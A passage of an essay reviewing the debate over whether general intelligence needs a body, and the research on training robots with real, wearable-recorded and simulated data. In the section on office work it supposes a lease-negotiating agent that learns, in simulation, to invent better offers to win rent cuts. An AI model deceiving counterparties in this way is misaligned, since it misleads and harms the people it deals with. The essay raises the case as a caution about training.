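2. Language leaves things out. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that someone has cooked it, that it is clean, and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. A list of every exception would be too long to use.
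3. Success in the real world is the only convincing proof. No test for AGI is generally accepted, and Tan and Jaiswal expect most researchers to remain unconvinced until a robot copes with uncontrolled situations for a long time.

The first argument is convincing for robots, but an architect can learn about floor loads from a table. The second argument is partly about how much a model has read. Most people know the exceptions about pork without having tried them all, and a model can learn them from many different texts even if no single sentence lists them. Tan and Jaiswal's own example supports this. They say any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat must in the end rely on other people having eaten similar ones. This requires somebody to have had a body, but not necessarily the one giving the explanation.

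The third argument is that general intelligence is harder to prove without a body, which could be true even if a body is unnecessary for it. A robot that ran a household for a year would impress people more than a high exam score, just as a driving test is more convincing than a written paper about driving.

If AGI means the ability to do everything a person can do, it needs a body by definition, because people can do physical tasks such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It doesn't follow that the thinking involved needs a body. A system that could direct a person or a borrowed robot through the task would have the relevant knowledge without having hands of its own.

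Definitions of embodiment cause similar trouble. Tan and Jaiswal's includes virtual environments, so the agents in XLand would count as embodied, although Tan and Jaiswal's third argument requires the real world. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) use a broader definition in *Position*. They call for embodied AI as the necessary next step towards AGI, but count anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its surroundings as embodied, including an intelligent router that manages network traffic. By that standard, a softbot like Etzioni's would also be embodied if it learned from its commands. Much of their disagreement with people who think a body is unnecessary is therefore about what "embodied" means.

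Paolo and colleagues also argue that language models are static because they learn from data that engineers have collected and don't change with experience. They attribute the models' tendency to make things up to a lack of any concern for the truth. They want agents that try to keep themselves in existence and so learn why truth matters. This is a reasonable criticism of a model that only copies text, but it applies less well to one that trains on whether its program runs or its proof is valid. Such a model gets a lower reward for being wrong, whether or not its survival is at stake.

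Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, bases his case on the amount of information. In a post quoted by Scientific American, he says that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. He assumes that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second and that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of training text for a large model.

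However, bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can learn. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, whereas a page of text may sum up years of work. Children born blind miss nearly all this visual data and still become intelligent adults, although they have touch, hearing and movement to learn from. LeCun's argument supports learning from video at least as much as it supports having a body. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's group at Meta, learned from video before it used any robot data.

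### Four abilities without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue instead that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They defend this by going through the four abilities in their definition of intelligence one at a time.

**Motivation.** An agent with a goal has to rank some states of the world above others, and word patterns alone don't provide that ranking. In animals it comes largely from the need to stay alive, and some theorists conclude that only living things can be intelligent. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a changing environment, and that a digital agent could have an equally demanding one. This seems right about behaviour. It doesn't settle whether the agent would care about its goal, but they say explicitly that an uncaring program could be intelligent.

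**Prediction.** Language models predict text extremely well, and Ma and Narayanan think prediction doesn't even require grounding. Of the four abilities, it is the most plausible without a body.

**Understanding causes.** They argue that an agent has to act and see what changes to learn what causes what, but that it can do this by running code or using online tools, without a physical environment. They also say that a program which never acts could not generalise beyond its training, which is probably too strong. People once had to experiment to find out that citrus fruit prevents scurvy, but everyone since has been able to read about it. However, an agent that experiments only on software won't learn from those experiments how physical objects behave, such as what makes a cup slip.

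Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad and a way to get more of the good ones. Reinforcement learning provides both in games such as chess and Go. Computer-checked proofs are a better example, because a proof checker tests the result against strict rules and mathematics is a much larger subject than any board game.

Ma and Narayanan make a good case that none of these four abilities individually needs a body. It doesn't follow that a digital environment is rich enough to produce all four at a human level in one agent. They concede that digital environments carry less information than the physical world, but call this a practical limit rather than a theoretical one. That distinction is enough to support their claim that a body isn't strictly necessary, but it is less helpful to someone trying to work out how to build such an agent.

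The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be "pure thinkers", which think without being able to sense anything. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. Mathematical thoughts are the easiest to imagine in a pure thinker, and language models have become very good at mathematics. But Chalmers's claim is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that any existing model is a pure thinker, or how a pure thinker could come to know about cups and kitchens.

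David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has used up much of the best human data and will have to learn its next abilities mostly from the results of its own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This kind of experience can be entirely digital. Silver and Sutton therefore agree with Brooks that intelligence has to come from interaction, and with Etzioni that the interaction need not be physical.

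### Borrowed experience

It is tempting to use the success of language models as an argument for claim (b), that general intelligence can arise without physical contact with the world:

- Language models have broad abilities.
- Language models have no bodies.
- Therefore broad abilities can arise without physical contact with the world.

Language models have no bodies, but the people who wrote their training text did. When a model predicts that a glass will break on a stone floor, it relies on what people who have dropped glasses wrote about it, which could be called borrowed grounding. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still holds that language models completely lack the sensory and motor grounding that connects people's words to things. But he suggests that human language, in very large amounts, has built-in constraints that may explain why the models' answers are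 so coherent.

Language models don't show that a mind could arise from simulation alone, because they learned from text, which is not a simulator and was written by people with bodies. Their success is almost no evidence of how a learner would develop in a simulated world without any human data. AdA is closer to that case because it learned entirely by playing in XLand, but its abilities hardly extended beyond XLand. AlphaProof isn't a clear example of learning without human data, since it began with human proofs.

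The same success does count against the claim that each learner needs a body of its own. Brooks expected reasoning to be fairly simple to add once a machine could perceive and move. Language models learned to reason first, and most still can't move anything. Defending Brooks by denying that they are really intelligent gets harder as they solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A weaker claim is still plausible: learning has to involve somebody's body, even if it isn't the learner's own.

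People also learn about some things, such as uranium, through other people's experience. But a human reader has seen metal and been ill, and can understand the new word through those experiences, much as Harnad's learner understands "zebra". A text-only model has no words learned from its own experience to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière think its words can still refer to things, but Harnad disagrees. In judging what a model can do, this dispute matters less than whether the model's answers are right.

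Borrowed grounding is limited to what people have recorded. Cookbooks explain how to tell when a banana is ripe, but hardly anyone has written down how many newtons it takes to hold one without bruising it. This fits the results of Xu's team, whose models did best on emotion, which people write about constantly, and worst on movement. It also fits the GPT-4o-mini results, where a few thousand human ratings closed most of the gap. If the gap had been due to lacking a body, ratings should have helped much less. But rating words is an easy test, and controlling a hand may require information that nobody can put into words or numbers without first measuring it on a robot.

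### The reality gap in office work

Lee argues that language models face the reality gap too, even though they do most of their work on computers. Lee observes that AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales. If intelligence were all that mattered, the change would probably have spread further by now.

Lee explains this by how well each task can be practised in simulation. A robot can learn to walk in a simulator because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado puts it, "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because of the contact between hammer and hand. Programming is at least as easy to simulate as walking. A programming language has exact rules, so a program behaves in training almost as it will in use. Mathematics became similar once models could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.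 Most office work involves clients, colleagues and competitors, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

Suppose a company trains an agent to negotiate office leases, with a language model playing the landlord. If the simulated landlord lowers the rent whenever the agent mentions a better offer, training will favour an agent that invents better offers. A real landlord may ask to see the offer or stop replying. This would be the same kind of failure as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, where the controller learned to prevent fireballs in a way that worked only in the learned simulation of the game. The company could vary the landlord's character at random, as roboticists vary friction in simulation, but this helps only if some of the simulated landlords behave like real ones.

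Unlike the floor, the office world also changes in response to the agent. In *tragedies of reality* (2024), the robotics researcher Alex Irpan notes that people who build language models keep running into problems that roboticists have had for years. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, became known for insisting that the film *Avatar 2* was not out yet, because it had the current year wrong. Later attempts to reproduce the mistake failed because the chatbot searched the web, found news articles about its own behaviour and corrected itself.

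Lee's argument explains the difference between programming and sales well, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest another possible explanation. A model that gives the right answer 97% of the time may still be too unreliable to deal with customers unsupervised, whereas a programmer can run tests and catch many of the mistakes. Professional rules and slow-moving organisations probably play a part too. Lee doesn't expect mass disruption of other professions in 2027 or 2028, and could be right for any of these reasons.

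Office agents have an advantage over robots because they can practise on real work without wearing out any hardware. A company can run a thousand copies of an agent on real correspondence, and the agents can also learn from records of work that people have already done. But the company can't speed up the replies. A court case may take years to show whether legal advice was good, and bad advice can harm the client in the meantime.

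A body would not help the agent much with any of this. A robot lawyer would have as much trouble predicting a judge as a program does, because both lack experience of how judges respond. The gap in office work is therefore evidence against learning from simulation alone, but not evidence that intelligence needs a body.

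## The case for real robot experience, 2018 to 2026

Unlike practice at office work, practice on a real robot requires a machine, a room and usually a person, so roboticists look for cheaper data. Besides simulators, they use videos of people working and recordings from hand-held grippers, which are copies of a robot's fingers, fitted with a camera, that a person uses to pick things up.

### Levine's argument against substitutes

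Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argues in the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) that such substitutes can't replace experience on real robots. The title compares them to a spork, which stands in for both a spoon and a fork and does neither job well.

Engineers who use a substitute for real robot data have to decide how it corresponds to the robot. To train a two-fingered gripper on a video of a person buttering bread, for example, they have to choose which of the person's fingers stand for the gripper's. That may work for holding the knife, but not for rolling it between the fingers. A simulator without liquids can't teach pouring, and a person can twist a hand-held gripper into positions that the robot's arm can't reach. The data helps only with situations that the substitute can show and the robot will face.

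Levine thinks the overlap also depends on the model, because a model that can tell the substitute from the real thing may learn to act differently in each. If the training data shows human hands turning keys and robot grippers stacking cups, a capable model could learn that only hands turn keys, and so might not turn a key with its own gripper. More capable models detect more differences, so on this view the overlap shrinks as models improve. Engineers can hide the difference, for instance by painting over the hands in the video, but this also removes details that a large model is good at detecting, such as where the fingers touched the key.

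Levine thinks the substitutes are useful as a supplement once a model has plenty of real robot data, much as watching Roger Federer helps tennis players only if they also play. The model has already learned from that data how its body moves, so a video only has to add something about what people do with keys.

One reader objected in the comments that real experience is obviously the best training data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players do most of their training in drills, which are also a substitute for real matches. The objection seems right, and Levine's argument doesn't include an estimate of how much real experience is needed.

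Levine's claim that more capable models get less out of substitutes is also doubtful, because a model that can tell two things apart can still learn about one from the other. A language model can easily distinguish French from English, yet it can use facts it learned from French text to answer a question in English. Physical Intelligence itself reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn robot tasks from human videos emerges as its models scale up. The models first needed training on a wide enough range of real scenes, tasks and robots, so the result supports Levine's advice to use video as a supplement, but it is evidence against his claim about more capable models.

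### A gap of 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) compares robots with large models of language and images to gauge how much real robot data would be enough. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything such a model trained on.

We can check this roughly for text. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Twenty trillion tokens make about 15 trillion words, which would take about 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping.

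Robot data has to combine video with the commands that moved the robot. People mostly produce it by teleoperation, repeatedly steering a robot through a task such as folding a towel. The largest such dataset Goldberg had seen reported contained about one year of data, which many robots had collected together in less than a year. At that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as language models have for training.

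Goldberg doubts there is a shortcut to teaching robots to handle objects. He thinks simulators get contact wrong, for much the same reasons that OpenAI's robot hand dropped its cube. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computer vision can't recover finger movements from it precisely enough.

The 100,000-year figure assumes a constant rate of data collection, but the rate has already risen. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is nearly 60 years of data per year, which would cut the wait to about 1,700 years, or to about 11 years if the rate doubled every year. Goldberg might not accept this data, though, because most of it comes from people wearing recording devices.

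He also assumes that robots need as many years of data as language models. They may need fewer, since a robot model usually starts from a network that has already learned from images and text what a shirt is, or more, since hours spent repeating a task such as folding towels produce very similar data. The estimate shows convincingly that robot data was very scarce in 2025, but it isn't much use for predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive.

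### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg's remedy is to put robots into paid work before they are general-purpose and record everything they do. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", such as planning an arm's path from geometry, which engineers can test and repair one module at a time.

His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages in warehouses. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The company also used the data to teach its machines a different skill, stacking packages. But five or six machines running nonstop could record 22 years of data in four years. The remedy can close the gap only if fleets become much larger.

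Levine also expects working robots to improve themselves. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gives 2030 as his median estimate, as of September 2025, for when robots will be able to run a household entirely by themselves.

*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that deployment data is worth less than it seems. Customers usually want a robot to succeed at least 97% of the time, and the easiest way to achieve this is to keep everything around the robot the same, so it rarely encounters anything new. To show how many situations are possible, the essay describes a two-armed mobile robot by 18 numbers and each object near it by six more. With ten possible values for each number, one object gives 10²⁴ combinations and five objects give 10⁴⁸. Most of these combinations don't matter, but a robot that inserts the same nut all day encounters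 almost none of the ones that do.

Useful failures also become rarer as the robot improves. A robot that makes 120 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them fails 12 times an hour. At 99.9%, it fails about once every eight hours. The essay's real example is a robot from the Chinese company Xiaomi that inserts nuts. Its success rate took about four months to rise from 90.2% to 98%.

This is a strong objection to learning general skills from robots in fixed jobs. It is weaker for driving, where the streets provide variety, and for homes, where a person can take over remotely when the robot gets stuck. Companies can also collect failures earlier, while a robot is still bad at its job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes partners that record demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to choose what to record next. One of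 them, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of its own spare parts after four days of this. Another runs a wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab.

### From grasping to laundry

Long before these models, a 2018 Google system called QT-Opt learned a single skill, picking objects out of bins, through practice on real robots. Seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 hours over four months, and were rewarded only for lifting something. A policy trained on those recordings alone grasped unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. This rose to 96% after 28,000 more attempts in which the arms used the policy as it improved. The arms also learned to separate crowded blocks and try again after a slip, without being shown how.

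QT-Opt could only grasp, and repeating four months of practice for every household skill would take too long. Physical Intelligence therefore trains one model on many tasks and robots. Its first, π0, came out in October 2024 and learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperation, roughly the one year in Goldberg's comparison. In April 2025, π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It had learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus much more data from other robots and the web.

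Both models mostly imitated people. Levine, in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a talk from 2026, says that most robot learning still works this way, and he wants robots to improve from what they do by themselves. The company's November 2025 model, π*0.6, does this in four steps:

1. The policy learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task on a real robot. A person takes over when it goes wrong.
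2. A second network learns from all the recordings to estimate how much longer the task will take from any given moment.
3. The training program grades each action with these estimates. If the estimate was 90 seconds and falls to 70 over the next five seconds, the robot has gained 15 seconds and the action counts as good. If it rises to 95, the robot has lost ten.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings again, including the bad ones, and receives the grade as part of its input. When it works, the program always asks for a good action.

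The policy can learn from bad attempts without copying them because they come with a grade. On the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled how many tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In March 2026, the company described a faster kind of practice that improves precise movements with a few hours of data.

These were still specialists, each trained further on its own task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a single model that does as well as they did. The Decoder reports this for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The model also folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no folding data, succeeding 80% of the time. Experienced operators did about as well on their first try at steering those arms through the task.

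The T-shirt result is good evidence that robots with different bodies can share experience, so a new robot doesn't need to repeat the practice of earlier ones. But π0.7 had learned folding from other real robots, so the result doesn't show that a robot could learn to fold if no robot had ever done it. The model was also trained on videos of people and material from the web, so we can't tell from this result how far robot data alone would go.

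### Half a million hours of human hands

Generalist has gone further than anyone in measuring what more physical data buys. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes how the company trained models on different amounts of its 270,000 hours and then trained each further on 16 groups of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More of the general data improved the predictions for every group. The error followed a power law:

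L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action, D is the number of recorded movements in the general data, and D_c and α are constants that the company fits for each group of tasks. The smaller α is, the more data it takes to reduce the error. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data if α is 0.3, and about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1.

A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, since one bad grip can ruin an otherwise accurate sequence. Generalist therefore also compared the models on real robots, without telling the evaluators which model was running, and the models trained on more general data succeeded more often. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as they received more data, while those with seven billion kept improving. The company also found that the variety and quality of data matter more than its volume,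 which fits the complaint about robots in fixed jobs.

By April 2026, the dataset had passed half a million hours. Generalist compared its new model, GEN-1, with GEN-0 and with a model that had no general training:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

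GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. Some of the improvement over GEN-0 comes from other changes, including practice by reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of more data. The company also says some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

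These results are harder for Levine to explain than anything in his company's own work. Generalist used no robot data in its general training. The data came from people wearing cheap recording devices during millions of ordinary activities, and Generalist then added only an hour of robot data for each task. Levine would class the recordings as a substitute for robot experience, yet they provided nearly all the training data. But they record real contact with real objects, so the results support learning from the physical world much more than they support learning on robots.

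The company's latest model needs even less robot data. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, after a single demonstration and no further training. Five minutes of data per task and a very brief round of training raised this to 83%. IoT Tech News (2026) points out that the tasks are short and simple. A 59% success rate is useless to a customer, but it suggests that a model can start to learn such tasks from far less than an hour of robot data.

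Another company, Dyna Robotics (2026), has dropped the recording devices and relies on video. In the same month, it announced DYNA-2, a model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video. That is about 114 years of footage, or about 170 years of a person's waking hours. Goldberg had thought video too imprecise for this.

Generalist also believes machines have to experience the physical world before "all the knowledge on Wikipedia can finally make sense." Its experiments with boxes and phones are evidence about whether a robot can learn a skill, but they don't test whether GEN-1 understands an encyclopedia better than a language model does.

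### Brooks on touch

Brooks, who has spent much of his career building robots that handle things, doubts that any amount of today's data will make them dexterous. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he says that before large datasets brought success in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, engineers had already worked out how to record the right signal and prepare it for the learner. Telephone companies, for instance, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs. There is no standard way to record, store or play back touch, and he calls it "probably dumb" to try to teach dexterity without one.

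He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much people depend on touch. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and a video of the hand records none of what they sense.

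The demonstration only partly supports Brooks. The woman was much faster with feeling in her fingertips, but she still lit the match without it, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. However, she had already learned to light matches with working fingertips, an advantage that a robot trained on video doesn't have.

Robots without a sense of touch have become fairly good with their hands. Physical Intelligence's models use camera images and the positions of the robot's joints to fold laundry and make coffee. A camera at the wrist can often show whether a cup is slipping. Brooks mentions a list by his colleague Benjie Holson of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Less than three months later, Physical Intelligence solved several of them by training its latest model further on those tasks.

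Brooks had partly anticipated this reply. He quotes Holson's explanation that robots can fold towels because the task needs little force, they only have to open and close their grippers, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Success at such tasks is little evidence that a robot could light a match. Brooks's prediction also concerns humanoids with dexterity like a person's, and most of the robots that have done well so far have two-fingered grippers. He is probably right that cameras alone won't be enough for everything a hand can do, but he seems to have underestimated how much useful work robots can do with only cameras.

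His argument counts against both simulators and most real robot data. OpenAI left the touch sensors out of its simulated hand because they were too hard to model, and an operator who steers a real robot by remote control usually feels very little of what it touches. One remedy he finds promising comes from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches, while the person feels some of the resistance. A real robot fitted with touch sensors can collect touch data even if nobody understands the physics of touch.

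### The limits of real practice

Real data is expensive. In *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, the investment firm Wing VC estimates that teleoperation costs more than $100 an hour. At $100 an hour, a year of continuous data would cost about $880,000, and Goldberg's 100,000 years would cost about $88 billion. A few technology companies could afford that, but no university could. Wearable devices are cheaper because they don't occupy a robot, which is a large part of their appeal.

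Practice by trial and error also wears out the robot. Motors heat up and cables fray, so the robot is slightly different after a month of practice. QT-Opt avoided much of the work of resetting objects because the bin more or less reset itself when the arm dropped something back in. If a robot broke plates while learning to wash dishes, someone would have to clear the sink and replace them.

Robots can still endanger bystanders after training, because even a well-trained model can behave in ways its owners don't expect. Generalist notes that GEN-1 sometimes reaches for falling objects although nobody taught it to. That helps if the object is a phone but could be dangerous if it is a hot pan, and the company considers such improvisation a possible liability.

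Rare events are the hardest to cover. Suppose a child grabs a robot's arm once in every 10,000 hours of work. A robot that works eight hours a day would encounter this about once in three and a half years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would encounter it nearly every day, but a company would first have to put them into homes without knowing how they would react. A simulator can produce the event as often as engineers like, though the simulated child may not pull exactly as a real one would.

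## Combining simulated and real experience, 2024 to 2026

A simulator can show a robot thousands of children grabbing its arm, and a few real recordings can show how hard a child actually pulls. To benefit from both, researchers train a single policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, which they call co-training. The usual version minimises

L = a · L_sim + (1 − a) · L_real

L_sim is the policy's average error in predicting the demonstrated actions in the simulated data, and L_real is the same for the real data. The simulation share, a, is the fraction of each training batch that comes from the simulator. At a share of 90%, a batch of 256 examples contains about 230 simulated ones and 26 real ones. When a = 1, the policy trains only on simulated data.

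Some papers use the same letter for the real share. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this, so its value of 0.75 is a simulation share of 25%. All shares below are simulation shares.

### Six tasks on two robots

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried the method in a kitchen and at a table. In the kitchen, a robot arm moved objects from the counter to the sink or a cabinet, and closed a cabinet door. At the table, a humanoid moved a cup, put a carton of milk on a shelf, and tipped a ping-pong ball out of a cup into a bowl. People recorded 50 real demonstrations of each kitchen task and 20 of each table task.

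Some of the simulated data came from what the team calls digital cousins. These have the same robot, goal, and kinds of objects and furniture as the real scene, but nobody copies the individual cups or measures the room exactly. The rest came from simulated kitchen tasks designed without the real tasks in mind. In both cases, a program turned a few dozen human demonstrations into thousands by cutting each one into pieces that involve a single object, shifting the pieces to suit new object positions, and rejoining them.

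| Training data | Average success on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| Real and unrelated simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and both | 83.2% |

A good part of the improvement comes from the door-closing task, where successes rose from one in ten trials to ten in ten with every kind of simulated data. Excluding that task, the average still rises from 52% with real data alone to 80% with the full mixture. The unrelated simulations may have helped less than reported, since the six individual scores average 73.5% rather than the published 76.8%. The kitchen data was also not entirely unrelated, because it included versions of all three real tasks.

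The simulated cameras had to be in roughly the right place. When the team left them in their default positions, success fell from 67% to 56% on the sink task and from 95% to 70% on the cup task. Rough alignment was enough, even though the simulated camera did not reproduce the fisheye effect of the humanoid's real camera.

Co-training also helped in situations missing from the real demonstrations. With objects that weren't in the real data, it raised success from 33% to 50% on the sink task and from 10% to 80% on the cup task. The team then removed every real demonstration with the object in the middle of the work area, and tested the robots with objects there. Because the simulated data did include the middle, co-training raised the arm's success rate from 11% to 28% and the humanoid's from 43% to 100%. The arm's 28% is still poor, so simulated examples of a situation don't always make up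 for missing real ones.

### How much one demonstration counts

The humanoid's cup task had 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. Suppose they are all equally long. The simulated demonstrations divide the share a among 1,000, and the real ones divide 1 − a among 20. One real demonstration therefore weighs

[(1 − a) / 20] ÷ [a / 1,000] = 50 · (1 − a) / a

times as much as a simulated one.

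| Simulation share | Weight of one real demonstration, compared with a simulated one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 5.6 |
| 98% | about 1 |
| 99% | about a half |
| 99.9% | about a twentieth |

Maddukuri and colleagues got their best result, 95% success, when 99% of the training examples were simulated. Simply pooling all the demonstrations would give a similar share, 98%, so this result does not show that the real data hardly mattered. An even split did worse, probably because the policy saw each of the 20 real demonstrations so often that it began to memorise them. When only one training example in a thousand was real, success fell to 60%, slightly below the 65% the robot achieved with no simulated data.

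No single share is best, because the weights depend on the sizes of the two datasets. The team used 90% for the kitchen arm and advises tuning the share for each new project.

### Pushing a block into place

Wei and colleagues studied one task in much more detail. A robot arm guided by two cameras has to use a rod to push a T-shaped block across a table into a marked position. A person steered the arm for the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 simulated ones.

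| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes of the best co-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | no improvement |

With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture the team tried did better than real data alone. Success dropped sharply when the team removed the last of the real data, so even a small amount helped a lot. With 150 real demonstrations, the test was too easy to show an improvement. A policy with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 trials about one time in twenty.

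For more precise results, the team replaced the real robot with a second simulator, which had different lighting and physics. This let them run 200 trials per policy. Co-training now helped even with 150 demonstrations from the second simulator. As the team increased the number of demonstrations from the first simulator to 4,000, success rose and then levelled off. Only more demonstrations from the second simulator raised the level at which it stopped improving.

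The error in predicted actions followed a power law. If S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and T the number from the target world, the error was roughly proportional to

S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587)

Doubling the target data (T) cuts this error by about a third, while doubling the simulated data (S) cuts it by about 18%, so one doubling of T has about the same effect as two doublings of S. These exponents apply only to this task, and the error seems to flatten slightly for the largest datasets.

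To find out what the simulated data contributed, the team checked which training examples most resembled the policy's actions on the real robot. Most were real, although the training data contained ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. The simulated examples mattered mainly in situations that the real demonstrations didn't cover. This would explain the plateau, because more simulated data adds little once those gaps are filled. It would also explain why ten real demonstrations were too few, since the policy has to learn from real data how the real block responds to a push.

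### Why perfect pictures did harm

The second simulator also let Wei and colleagues change one difference between the two worlds at a time. Errors in the colours of objects had the least effect. Errors in physics mattered more, and removing them improved success by 15.5%. In the simplified physics, the block moved only while something pushed it, so a policy could learn pushes that would send a block with momentum too far. Errors in colour don't change which push is correct. The team admits that a shift in colour is hard to compare with a shift in the block's centre of mass, and expects physics errors to matter less when a robot holds an object firmly.

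Making the simulated pictures look exactly like the target world helped when the two worlds had the same physics, but slightly reduced success when the physics differed. With different physics, the same picture required one push in the simulator and another in the target world, and the policy had no information about which world it was in. When the team labeled each example with the world it came from, the policy recovered the lost performance.

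The policies trained on both real and simulated data had learned to distinguish the two. A small classifier could identify whether the data was real or simulated with 100% accuracy from activity in the network's image-processing layers, and with 74% to 93% accuracy from activity in the last layer before the action.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found much the same on three harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug. They argue that a network has to represent simulated and real scenes similarly enough for skills to carry over, but differently enough that it doesn't mix up the actions that work in each. In their tests, policies did worse on two of the three tasks when the two worlds differed only in physics than when they also looked different.

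They then combined a label for each example with training that made the rest of the network's representation more similar for simulated and real data. With 50 real demonstrations per task, the real robot succeeded in 25 of 90 trials without simulated data, 46 with ordinary co-training and 63 with the combined method. Both co-training figures use the best of three proportions of simulated data for each task, which somewhat inflates them. The best results generally came with between 70% and 98.4% simulated data.

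This qualifies the case for more realistic simulators. More realistic images are useful, but if the simulated physics is still wrong, the policy needs some sign of whether it is in simulation or the real world. Levine had worried that a capable model would detect such signs and learn to act differently in each setting. These experiments suggest that detecting the difference can help make simulated data useful.

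### Does more simulated data stop helping?

Several later studies found a plateau, often much earlier than Wei's team had. In *RoboDream* (2026), which generates demonstrations with a world model, a policy with 50 real demonstrations stopped improving after about 200 generated ones. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) reports a plateau at about 150 on two drawer tasks. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), however, raising the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 increased one policy's success rate from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. Another type of policy, ACT, stayed at zero on both tasks whatever the mixture. A 5:1 ratio is low compared with the other studies, so the policy that improved may not have reached its plateau.

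The level of the plateau also depends on which simulated demonstrations the policy learns from. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, had 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking cubes, and only ten real ones. They selected half of the simulated demonstrations in four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation, run it on the real robot, and record ten successful attempts.
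2. For each simulated demonstration, estimate whether giving it slightly more weight in training would make those ten successes more likely.
3. Pick demonstrations that make the successes more likely, and prefer ones that support different successes from those already picked.
4. Train a new policy on the chosen demonstrations and the ten real successes.

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
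| 10 real | 16.7% |
| 10 real and all 1,200 simulated | 25.8% |
| 10 real and 600 simulated, picked at random | 25.8% |
| 10 real and 600 simulated, chosen by this method | 85.8% |

Halving the dataset at random made no difference on average, so the improvement came from choosing which demonstrations to keep. Every simulated demonstration had succeeded in simulation, but many apparently taught movements that don't work on the real robot. The effect may be unusually large because the team used only ten real demonstrations. When they tested the method from one simulator to another, with 500 to 1,000 demonstrations from the target simulator, the best selections beat the full dataset by only 6 to 10 percentage points.

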